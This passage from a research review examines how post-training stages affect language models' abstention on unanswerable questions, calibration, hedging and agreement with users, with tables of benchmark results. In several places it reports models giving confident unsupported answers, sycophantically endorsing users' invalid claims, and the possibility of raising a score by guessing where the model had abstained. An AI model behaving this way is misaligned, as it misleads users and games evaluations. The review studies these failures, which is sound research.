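The scoring also treats any abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even though the largest of the original InstructGPT models answered only 10.6% of the dataset's answerable questions correctly. A model could therefore raise its F1 by giving confident wrong answers to questions it had previously declined to answer.

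### Calibration and avoidance on answerable questions

Two widely cited results that seem to conflict with these findings both come from questions that have answers. In the first, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after pretraining, and that post-training made its calibration clearly worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

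Later findings differ on how general this is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base Mistral 7B with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which rewards accurate probabilities in pretraining and SFT but not in DPO. This fits the formula for preference training in the previous section, where a response's odds change with its reward, regardless of its chance of being correct.

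*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in contrast to the GPT-4 result, post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the base models at every size. Their confidence was also a better guide to which answers were correct. The two studies used different training recipes and confidence measures, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. But the GPT-4 result no longer supports a general claim that post-training damages calibration.

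A model's calibration on multiple-choice exams is weak evidence of how it handles unanswerable questions. No answer to such a question can be right, so any confidence in one is too high. A model could be perfectly calibrated on exam questions and still name a host for the 2050 Olympics. A multiple-choice exam also gives the model no chance to object to the question.

The second result is about avoidance, which means failing or refusing to answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied several families of models on tasks of varying difficulty. The main finding was that larger and more extensively trained models tend to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question, according to a comment for Science Media Centre Spain by Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads an AI and data research group at the Open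 University of Catalonia.

The fall in avoidance after tuning is probably the best early evidence for the worry that training for helpfulness makes models answer unanswerable questions. However, the models also differed in size, and a larger model can draw on more information to produce a plausible guess. Avoidance can also mean different things before and after tuning. A base model that drifts into unrelated text avoids answering without recognizing a limit to its knowledge, so some of the fall may reflect models learning to respond to the question.

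Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still attempting tasks beyond their ability. The examples are anecdotal, and all come from tuned models. The trend has exceptions, such as GPT-5-mini, which guesses less than the earlier o4-mini.

### Lost facts and empty answers

A model often needs the relevant fact to detect a false premise. If it can't retrieve the author of "Tom Sawyer", it has no basis for rejecting the question about Orwell. Tuning could therefore increase unsupported answers by making facts harder to retrieve, even if it didn't change the model's tendency to abstain.

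Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found such a loss in some models while competing in a shared task, a contest where all teams work on the same problem. Each system receives a subject and a relation, such as a person and their city of death, and must list all the correct answers from a model's memory. The correct list is empty for nearly 20% of the test items. For example, Barack Obama is alive, so he has no city of death. On these items, an empty list scores 1 and a guess scores 0.

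A system using the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 overall, compared with 0.568 for one using the tuned version. The base system also scored higher on each of the three relations that include empty answers.

| Relation | Base system | Tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| City of death | 0.570 | 0.480 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.872 | 0.784 |
| Countries that share a land border | 0.958 | 0.946 |

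The two systems differed in much more than tuning. Each prompt in the base system contained 4 to 12 completed lines followed by an unfinished one, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". For relations where the list of answers could be empty, about a third of the completed lines read "none". The system collected 64 to 256 completions per item and, for relations with lists of answers, kept those whose frequency passed thresholds fitted to training data. For cities of death, a separate step first checked whether the person was alive. The tuned system used the chat interface, with its own examples, hints, yes-or-no checks and fitted scoring.

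Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion-based system on four pairs of models, changing only the weights. In a separate test of 100 questions about the areas of places, they measured how often at least one of 8 to 12 samples contained the correct answer.

| Model | Overall score lost with tuned weights | Correct area in at least one sample, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% → 69% |
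| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% → 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% → 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% → 77% |

For Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for 0.085 of the original gap of 0.116, and the change of system accounts for the rest. Even 0.085 may overstate the loss, because a completion format suits a base model. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts, but the facts may still be stored and rarely come out in this format. Gemma 2 27B lost nothing overall, so instruction tuning does not always cause a large loss.

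There is less evidence about abstention itself. In deciding whether to return an empty list, the final base system had a recall of 0.892 and a precision of 0.722. Across 475 test items, these figures imply that it abstained correctly on about 83 of the 93 items with no answer and wrongly on about 32 of the other 382, a false-refusal rate of about 8%. That is a good result for a system built on a base model, but the paper gives no matching figures for the tuned model. The tuned model's higher scores on relations that can have empty answers could come entirely from items that do have an answer.

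The abstentions also come largely from the voting rule. If the model named a different city in every sample, the system would return an empty list, even though each response was an unsupported answer. The base model sometimes named the same city repeatedly for a living person, which the voting rule could not catch. The separate check on whether the person was alive was meant to catch these errors, and it raised abstention F1 from 0.773 to 0.798. The study is therefore good evidence that a base model can support reliable abstention with enough help, but weak evidence that tuning made the model itself less willing to abstain.

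### Combined stages, undisclosed data and different prompts

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures only the net effect of all the training in between, which can hide the effects of individual stages. For example, without InstructGPT's results for the intermediate SFT model, we might credit RLHF with the whole drop in invented content.

Developers often don't publish how they turned a base model into a tuned one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names RLHF but gives no further details of the training method or how OpenAI built the dataset. InstructGPT is well documented, but Yin and colleagues tested versions that OpenAI offered to customers, and OpenAI said that its deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method. Their result therefore can't be attributed specifically to SFT or to RLHF. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.085 points lower after tuning, while Gemma 2 27B did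 not score lower, but the comparison doesn't show which part of Google's training made the difference.

Comparing only a base model and its final tuned version can't show which training stage caused a change, even with more questions or better scoring. Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama base models with their Instruct versions on a much wider range of unanswerable questions than SelfAware covers, but their comparison has the same limitation. The choice of prompt would also still affect the results. In their tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention without significantly reducing responses to answerable questions, but a base model hasn't been trained to treat such a prompt as an instruction.

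## Tests of the same model after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each training stage of Tulu 3, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions where a program can check compliance. Three studies have tested the 8-billion-parameter version. After DPO, it abstained more on unanswerable questions and became more confident on answerable ones, including when it was wrong.

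### AbstentionBench on the Tulu 3 checkpoints

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those where abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. They also made three new datasets from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The resulting 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions. Each model gives one response per question, and the LLM judge described earlier decides whether the model abstained.

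The table gives mean abstention recall across the datasets, with accuracy on the answerable questions beside it.

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
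| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

DPO raised mean recall by 0.10 at both model sizes, more than any other stage. The odds of abstaining rose by a factor of about 1.5 in each case. These results are evidence against the idea that preference training teaches models to answer unanswerable questions. The formula for preference training given earlier predicts this increase if the preference data rewarded abstaining slightly more than answering. This interpretation is rough because the averages combine very different kinds of question.

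A general increase in refusals probably doesn't explain the higher recall, because precision held up on most kinds of question and accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.09 at both model sizes during the same stage.

Llama 3.1 Instruct starts from the same base weights as Tulu 3, but Meta trained it on its own data in several rounds of SFT and DPO. At 8B, its recall is 0.22 higher than the base model's, while the final Tulu 3 model's is 0.07 higher. This 0.15 gap is larger than the effect of any single Tulu 3 stage, so the choice of training recipe can matter more than whether a model has been through DPO. At 70B, the two models have almost the same recall.

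The training recipe also seems to affect whether larger models abstain better. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that size hardly helps, based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which scores 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 at 8B, 70B and 405B. But the 70B Tulu 3 models score 0.14 or 0.15 higher than the 8B ones at every stage after the base model.

### Missing context and outdated questions

Over SFT and DPO, recall improved on most kinds of question but fell on those with missing context, dropping sharply at SFT. A typical example is a word problem about how many eggs are left that omits the starting number. The 70B checkpoints showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was also weaker than its base model on questions with missing context and on subjective questions.

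Missing-context questions make up 12 of the 20 datasets, so they strongly influence the mean. Kirichenko and colleagues split two of the other datasets by question type, for 30 sets in all. Suppose the mean is taken over those 30 sets and recall on missing context fell by 0.20 at SFT. Average recall on the other sets would then have had to rise by about 0.12 to produce the 0.01 drop in the 8B mean. A small change in the mean can therefore result from large changes in opposite directions.

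Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the open post-training datasets contain few prompts with missing context. They did not test this explanation, which would require adding such prompts to the SFT data and retraining. It fits how SFT works, because a word problem with a missing number looks much like a complete one, and the demonstrations for complete problems always give an answer.

Tulu 3's training data offers some indirect support. It includes the training questions from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench uses seven subsets of CoCoNot's test questions, which cover matters such as false premises and unknown answers but not missing context. Tulu 3 was therefore trained on questions resembling some of those where it improved. This overlap also makes its gains less impressive, since a model trained without CoCoNot might not improve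 as much. Kirichenko and colleagues list the overlap as a limitation.

Question format is another possible cause that the study doesn't rule out. Half of the 12 missing-context datasets use multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, but only one of the other 18 does. One of those six, MediQ, asks medical exam questions with all the patient's details removed, and even the leading assistants hardly ever abstained on it. SFT teaches a model to follow the format of a question, which for multiple choice means picking an option. Some of the drop could therefore come from better instruction-following rather than a weaker ability to notice missing details. Comparing the open-ended and multiple-choice datasets at each stage would help settle this.

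On outdated questions, the Tulu 3 models became less precise, meaning that a larger share of their abstentions were on questions they should have answered. The way these questions were labeled makes this less worrying than it sounds. For FreshQA, a dataset about current affairs, Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions from October 28 and December 18, 2024, and labeled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed between them. A model can't identify which facts changed in those seven weeks. If it adds a warning about its cutoff date to every answer about current events, which many users would consider sensible, the judge may count each warning as an abstention, which lowers precision whenever the answer stayed the same.

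### Whether the drop after RLVR is meaningful

Kirichenko and colleagues report that RLVR degraded abstention, and suggest that training on clear-cut rewards carries over poorly to uncertain questions. The mean score fell by 0.02 at 8B and 0.01 at 70B. Because of rounding, the 70B drop could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.02.

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily create a false difference. On the hand-labeled responses, the judge caught 83% of abstentions, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other responses. If r is the true recall, the measured recall is

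0.83r + 0.09(1 − r)

If the judge has these error rates at every stage, measured differences will be smaller than true ones. A measured drop of 0.02 would correspond to a true drop of about 0.027.

The judge's error rates may change between training stages. Suppose true recall is 0.6 before and after RLVR, but the judge catches 80% of the final model's abstentions instead of 83% because that model words them differently. Measured recall would fall by 0.018 with no change in behavior. The human check could not have detected such a shift, because none of its 150 responses came from Tulu 3. Only about 60 of them were abstentions, so the 83% figure is also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

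The RLVR drop is too small to rely on from these numbers alone. There is mild evidence that it is real: it appears at both model sizes, and in theory, rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention. The DPO gain is more reliable, because the judge's hit rate would have to rise by about 17 points to produce it artificially. Stronger evidence that training for correct answers reduces abstention comes from two dedicated reasoning models, whose recall was 24% lower on average than that of the models they were built from.

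### Twelve checkpoints on answerable questions

Moon compared the SFT, preference-trained and final versions of four open models: Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B Instruct and SmolLM3 3B. The experiment on stated scoring rules described earlier used the same 12 checkpoints. All the questions have answers.

One test used 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence, defined as the average probability a model gives to its chosen option minus its accuracy. Another used 1,000 trivia questions, with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right was below 75%. Each cell in the table shows results after SFT, after preference training and for the final model.

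| Model | Overconfidence | Abstention on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.18 → 0.26 → 0.27 | 48% → 70% → 70% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.19 → 0.25 → 0.27 | 5% → 6% → 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.10 → 0.24 → 0.27 | 3% → 3% → 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.16 → 0.25 → 0.23 | 7% → 12% → 10% |

Between SFT and preference training, the models gave their chosen options higher probabilities but accuracy barely changed, so overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average. Moon found that a single correction to the spread of each model's probabilities removed nearly all of the difference in calibration between the two stages. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Preference training therefore seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The four models are not independent evidence, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same recipe, and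 three of the four use related preference data.

Although the models became more confident, preference training left abstention on trivia the same or higher in all four, and raised it by 22 points in OLMo 3. These abstentions would count as false refusals under the definition used for unanswerable questions, but many were probably good decisions, because the 12 checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when told never to abstain. Under the 75% rule, which penalizes wrong answers heavily, all four models scored better after preference training, although they would have scored better still by abstaining every time.

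The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the training stage did. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% under the 75% rule, and from 4% to 54% with no scoring rule. Because this instruction both offers abstention and restricts the format, Moon tried other wordings, either under the 75% threshold or with no threshold. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while inviting the model to say "I don't know" gave 55%. Offering abstention therefore appears to matter more than restricting the format.

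The line's effect also differed greatly between models trained with nearly the same recipe. With no scoring rule, it raised abstention from 1% to 81% in the final OLMo 2 model, but from 2% to 23% in the final Tulu 3 model. A stage that seems to reduce abstention under one prompt might not do so under another. The AbstentionBench results could also depend on the prompt, so the Tulu 3 comparison is worth repeating with one that offers abstention as a reply.

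Moon also checked the grading at each stage, which AbstentionBench did not do. The LLM grader agreed with the reviewed labels on 97% of SFT responses and 94% of responses from both later stages. A three-point drop in agreement is about large enough to produce the small RLVR effect in AbstentionBench, although this drop occurred between SFT and preference training. The results also depended on how abstention was defined. The LLM grader found that OLMo 3 abstained 70% of the time both before and after its final stage. Under a stricter rule that required an explicit statement in the first sentence, abstention fell from about 73% to 62%.

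### Confident errors in Tulu 3

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers to which the model assigned a high probability. They asked the models 22,267 answerable trivia questions and told them to reply with only a name. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

All three studies tested Tulu 3 8B, so their results can go side by side.

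| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall on unanswerable questions | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions | – | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Confident wrong answers to trivia | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Share of confident answers that were wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

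Confident errors increased more than thirteenfold between the base model and the final one. Much of the increase came from the model being confident more often, including when it was right. The share of confident answers that were wrong grew by a smaller factor, from 4% to 13%. A 13% error rate doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because the confidence score averages over tokens. If each token in a three-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95 but the probability of the whole answer is 0.86.

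Huang and colleagues give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the base Llama 3.1 8B model in different parts of the paper, apparently on the same questions, so the exact counts may be unreliable. The reported increase after SFT is far larger than the differences between these counts, so it is still credible that confident errors increased.

It is less clear how much of the first increase, from base model to SFT, comes from training itself, because the chat template may account for much of it. Huang and colleagues tested three other tuned models with and without their chat templates. For Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, and the tuned model made 637 with its template but only 108 without it, so removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase. The same change eliminated 66% of the increase for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues concluded that changes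 in the weights explain most of the overconfidence, but these counts suggest otherwise. The plain prompt also dropped the instruction to reply with only a name, so longer replies may explain part of the fall.

Reply length has a large effect on this measure. For example, Zephyr, another open model built in stages, made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The count fell after SFT because the model answered in sentences, which can be worded in many ways, and this lowered the average probability of its tokens. The model had not become more cautious. After DPO its wrong answers were longer still, averaging 41 tokens compared with 12.5 after SFT, even though the prompt asked for a name. If Tulu 3's DPO stage also lengthened replies to open-ended questions, those replies would have had more room for caveats, which the AbstentionBench judge can count as abstentions.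 That might account for some of the DPO gain in recall.

Huang and colleagues attribute the errors after DPO to its loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected response widens. They argue that because this gives training no natural stopping point, it pushes probabilities toward extremes even when the model lacks the relevant fact. They tested this on Mistral 7B by limiting how far the gap could grow. After eight passes through the preference data, the limit reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559, but after one pass it made almost no difference (1,630 against 1,591). This is decent evidence that the explanation holds for prolonged DPO, but much weaker evidence that it holds for a short run.

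### How abstention and confidence can rise together

The studies put different demands on the model, so they don't contradict each other. When a question offers four letters to choose from or asks for only a name, the model has little room to object and has to put its probability on some answer. Most AbstentionBench questions are open-ended, so a model can say that nobody knows or that the premise is wrong.

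After preference training, a model might correctly identify a question about the host of the 2050 Olympics as one that nobody can answer yet, but assign 97% probability to the wrong birthplace for an obscure footballer. Its abstention recall and its number of confident errors would both rise. Identifying unanswerable questions is a different skill from judging which facts one has learned, and the Tulu 3 results suggest that training can improve the first while making a model's confidence in its factual answers less reliable.

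The sharpening of probabilities that Moon found could even improve responses to some kinds of unanswerable question while making others worse. Suppose training squares the odds of abstaining rather than answering. If a model abstained 60% of the time on obviously open questions and 40% of the time on questions with a missing detail, those rates would become 69% and 31%. This is only a possibility, since none of the three studies measured these odds on unanswerable questions.

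Greater confidence seems most likely to do harm when a question contains a false premise. A model that is sure of a wrong fact may not notice that a question conflicts with the right one. Models may also become more willing to go along with whatever the user says. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how far a user's stated opinion shifts a model's own judgment, using checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B and three other open models. Post-training increased agreement with the user in all four. The largest increase was at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of the stated opinion rose from 19 to 42 points.

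In AbstentionBench, Tulu 3 generally got better at handling false premises over the SFT and DPO stages. We might have expected preference training to make it accept more of them, since a false premise is also something the user has asserted. One plausible reason for the improvement is that its training data included CoCoNot questions that called for correcting a premise. Another is that accepting a false premise can require a model to go against a fact it has learned, while agreeing with an opinion, such as that a paper is good, does not.

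Researchers would need to train several copies of one model on the same questions with different methods to separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its data. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, did this for answerable mathematics problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model's confidence before reasoning predicted success slightly better than chance, and the SFT copy's was close to chance. The copy trained with reinforcement learning tended to start out more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. A similar experiment on unanswerable questions would show whether the gain at Tulu 3's DPO stage came from the method or from the examples in its preference data.

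## Whether raters and reward models prefer direct answers

A popular explanation for unsupported answers is that human raters prefer direct answers, reward models learn to score such answers highly, and preference training then makes the assistant produce more of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tulu 3 abstained more on unanswerable questions after DPO. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for evidence of each step. They studied hedging on questions that have answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about abstention.

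### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues examined the four datasets used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant. Two came from OpenAI and cover web-based answers and summaries, one was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and one was synthetic. The team counted the texts containing a hedge, such as "I think it's", or an emphatic phrase, such as "I'm 100% certain".

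| Phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with the phrase won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two because every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic ones, and hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters therefore disliked hedges more than they liked certainty, and they did not favor emphatic texts over plain ones.

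Another of the team's experiments suggests that emphasis didn't help because a plain answer already sounds confident. In it, 25 people saw the start of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged statements only about 10% of the time.

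The difference in the preference data is small, and the hedges themselves may not cause it. When the team asked nine models to express their certainty on exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected more of them. Even a slight preference can have a large effect on the trained model when the KL penalty is weak. The cause of the preference matters for unanswerable questions, where a confident answer is wrong. Raters who dislike errors would favor abstention there if they noticed the error, but raters who dislike uncertainty would not.

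### From raters to reward models

The OpenAssistant reward model preferred direct answers much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score 30 common ways of opening a response to 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but hedged texts won 47% of their comparisons in the data. The reward model may have exaggerated a small preference, or it may have scored these short openings unreliably because they were unlike its training texts. The test also used questions about countries' capitals, which are settled facts, so a low score for "I think it's" is reasonable. It can't show how the model would score the same words on a question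 nobody can answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the response fixed. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and made two copies of each response. One copy had an added line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other had a line stating 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the worse response high confidence and the better one low confidence, the reward models ranked the worse response first much more often than before.

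Raters probably did not teach this preference directly, because, as Leng and colleagues point out, the data for training reward models generally has no stated confidence scores. The reward models must have extended something else they had learned, perhaps a preference for confident wording, to a new format. An audit of the raters' choices can therefore miss biases that appear only when a reward model scores unfamiliar text.

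### From reward models to assistants

Zhou and colleagues prompted base, SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3, and base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, to express their certainty. The base and SFT models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the reverse was true of the RLHF models. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from SFT, and it uses one model per stage. The result also applies only to the phrases models choose when asked to express certainty. With the standard exam prompt, which didn't ask for this, only 5% of the deployed models' answers contained a hedge or an emphatic phrase.

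Changing the reward and retraining gives stronger evidence. Leng and colleagues first confirmed that models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO stated higher confidence than their SFT versions on a set of common-sense questions. They then tried two repairs. One continued training the reward model on responses with random confidence scores, so that it preferred high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other left the reward model alone and changed the reward it passed on to

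r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average and states 90% confidence gains 0.8. One that scores 1 point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8.

Both repairs made stated confidence track accuracy better than ordinary reinforcement learning did. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3 8B's average gap between confidence and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 6.44 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.73. A control run with the same requests for confidence but the original reward model was less well calibrated than either repair, which is good evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the assistant. The repairs may not help with unanswerable questions, because both rely on the existing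 preferences to identify good responses. If a reward model scores an invented answer above average, the formula increases the assistant's reward for being confident in it.

More recent assistants still hedge poorly unless told to hedge. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used people's ratings to train a small model to score how confident hedging phrases sound. They measured how often a correct answer sounded more confident than a wrong one, counting abstentions as zero confidence. For Qwen3-235B on the factual questions of SimpleQA, this was 51%, almost chance. It rose to 70% when the prompt asked the model to hedge if unsure. GPT-5-mini went from 76% to 81% on the same questions. These models evidently have some information about their own reliability that they don't express by default. A learned tendency not to hedge would explain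 this, but Tao and colleagues tested no base models, so there could be another cause.

### Agreement with the user

For false premises, a preference for agreement may matter more than a preference for confidence, because the right response contradicts the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a persuasive response that agreed with the user over a correct one. Selecting responses with high reward scores, or training a model to produce them, also sometimes made answers less truthful.

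However, agreement is often the right response, so a general preference for it may not be a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this in an audit of three human preference datasets. An LLM grader labeled the validity of each user claim and how strongly each response endorsed it. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

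| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in every dataset the most common result was that both responses agreed with the claim equally. Much of the preference is for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. This weakens the broad reading of Sharma and colleagues' result, in which raters simply reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters clearly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, and a model trained on their votes could learn to accept bad premises. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn to associate agreement itself with reward.

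The raters' instructions may explain some of the differences. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. A rater who imagines being a mistaken user may well adopt the user's mistake. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, who can vote for whichever response they like. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study how values differ. The datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

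OpenAI's rating instructions for InstructGPT favored both helpfulness and acknowledging uncertainty. When a question has a false premise, these instructions could lead a rater to prefer either a full answer that accepts the premise or a vague statement that nobody knows, though neither corrects the premise.

### Clarifying questions

When a question is underspecified, the best response may be to ask what the user means, but a rater who sees only that reply can't tell whether asking will help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters in this position prefer a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning, but they did not measure raters' choices.

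Their alternative is to judge a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. They used questions with several accepted answers and treated each answer as the one that a different user wanted. A model played each user and replied to the clarifying question, and the assistant then answered. If a question has three readings, a direct answer can satisfy only one of the three users. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for two of them gets the preferred label. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

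They trained three models to either answer or ask a question, first with SFT and then with DPO on these labels. The average number of turns per conversation shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Asked a clarifying question, SFT → DPO | Answer F1, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% → 56% | 21.3 → 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% → 57% | 28.2 → 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% → 61% | 20.3 → 24.6 |

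Preference training therefore made the models ask more clarifying questions when the labels favored asking, as the theory predicts, but the extra questions were poorly targeted at ambiguity. Llama 2's choices of when to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognizing when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

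The paper also compares the new labels, which come from simulated conversations, with Starling, an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies. Models trained on the new labels scored 4 to 6 points higher on answer F1. Both methods ranked only clarifying questions, so the comparison shows that Starling was worse at picking useful questions, but not whether it scores direct answers higher than clarifying questions. The new labels also had an advantage because they rewarded matching the expected answers, which is close to what the final test measured.

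### LLM judges in place of raters

Language models can also supply the preferences, and they may penalize hedges more than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with *EMBER*, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" to responses without changing their content. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. The table covers 844 GPT-4 responses that people had marked correct.

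| Judge | Accepts the plain answer | Accepts the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The hedges hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 items was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But these judges had the reference answer, so the result shows that people can disregard a hedge when they know what is correct. Raters of preference data usually have no reference answer and may rely instead on how confident a response sounds.

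Some of the added phrases also resemble refusals. One example in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A judge that rejects this answer may be mistaking it for a refusal rather than penalizing its uncertainty.

Hedges can have a large effect on comparisons between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone. The drop is surprising because hedges had little effect on the same judge in the table. It suggests that hedges hurt a response's evaluation more when the judge has no reference answer to check against. A developer who used this judge to label preference pairs would train the model to stop hedging, whatever human raters think.

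A badly worded rubric for an LLM judge can also make a model more agreeable, though LLM grading doesn't always have this effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against an LLM judge, using grading criteria built around values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, criteria that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

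### Abstentions scored against unsupported answers

The most direct test is to give a reward model an abstention and an unsupported answer to the same question and see which scores higher. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes such pairs in ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs for testing judges. Each question comes with a passage. In one part of the benchmark, the passage contains the answer, and the judge should prefer the response that gives it. In another part, the passage lacks the answer, and the judge should prefer a refusal, such as one saying the context is insufficient. Some of these questions may be answerable from other sources, so the test is closest to questions that are unanswerable because context is missing.

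In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran these pairs through a range of models. They had only about 50 test pairs of each kind.

| Model | Prefers the answer when the passage supports it | Prefers the refusal when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70% | 2% |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 89% | 32% |
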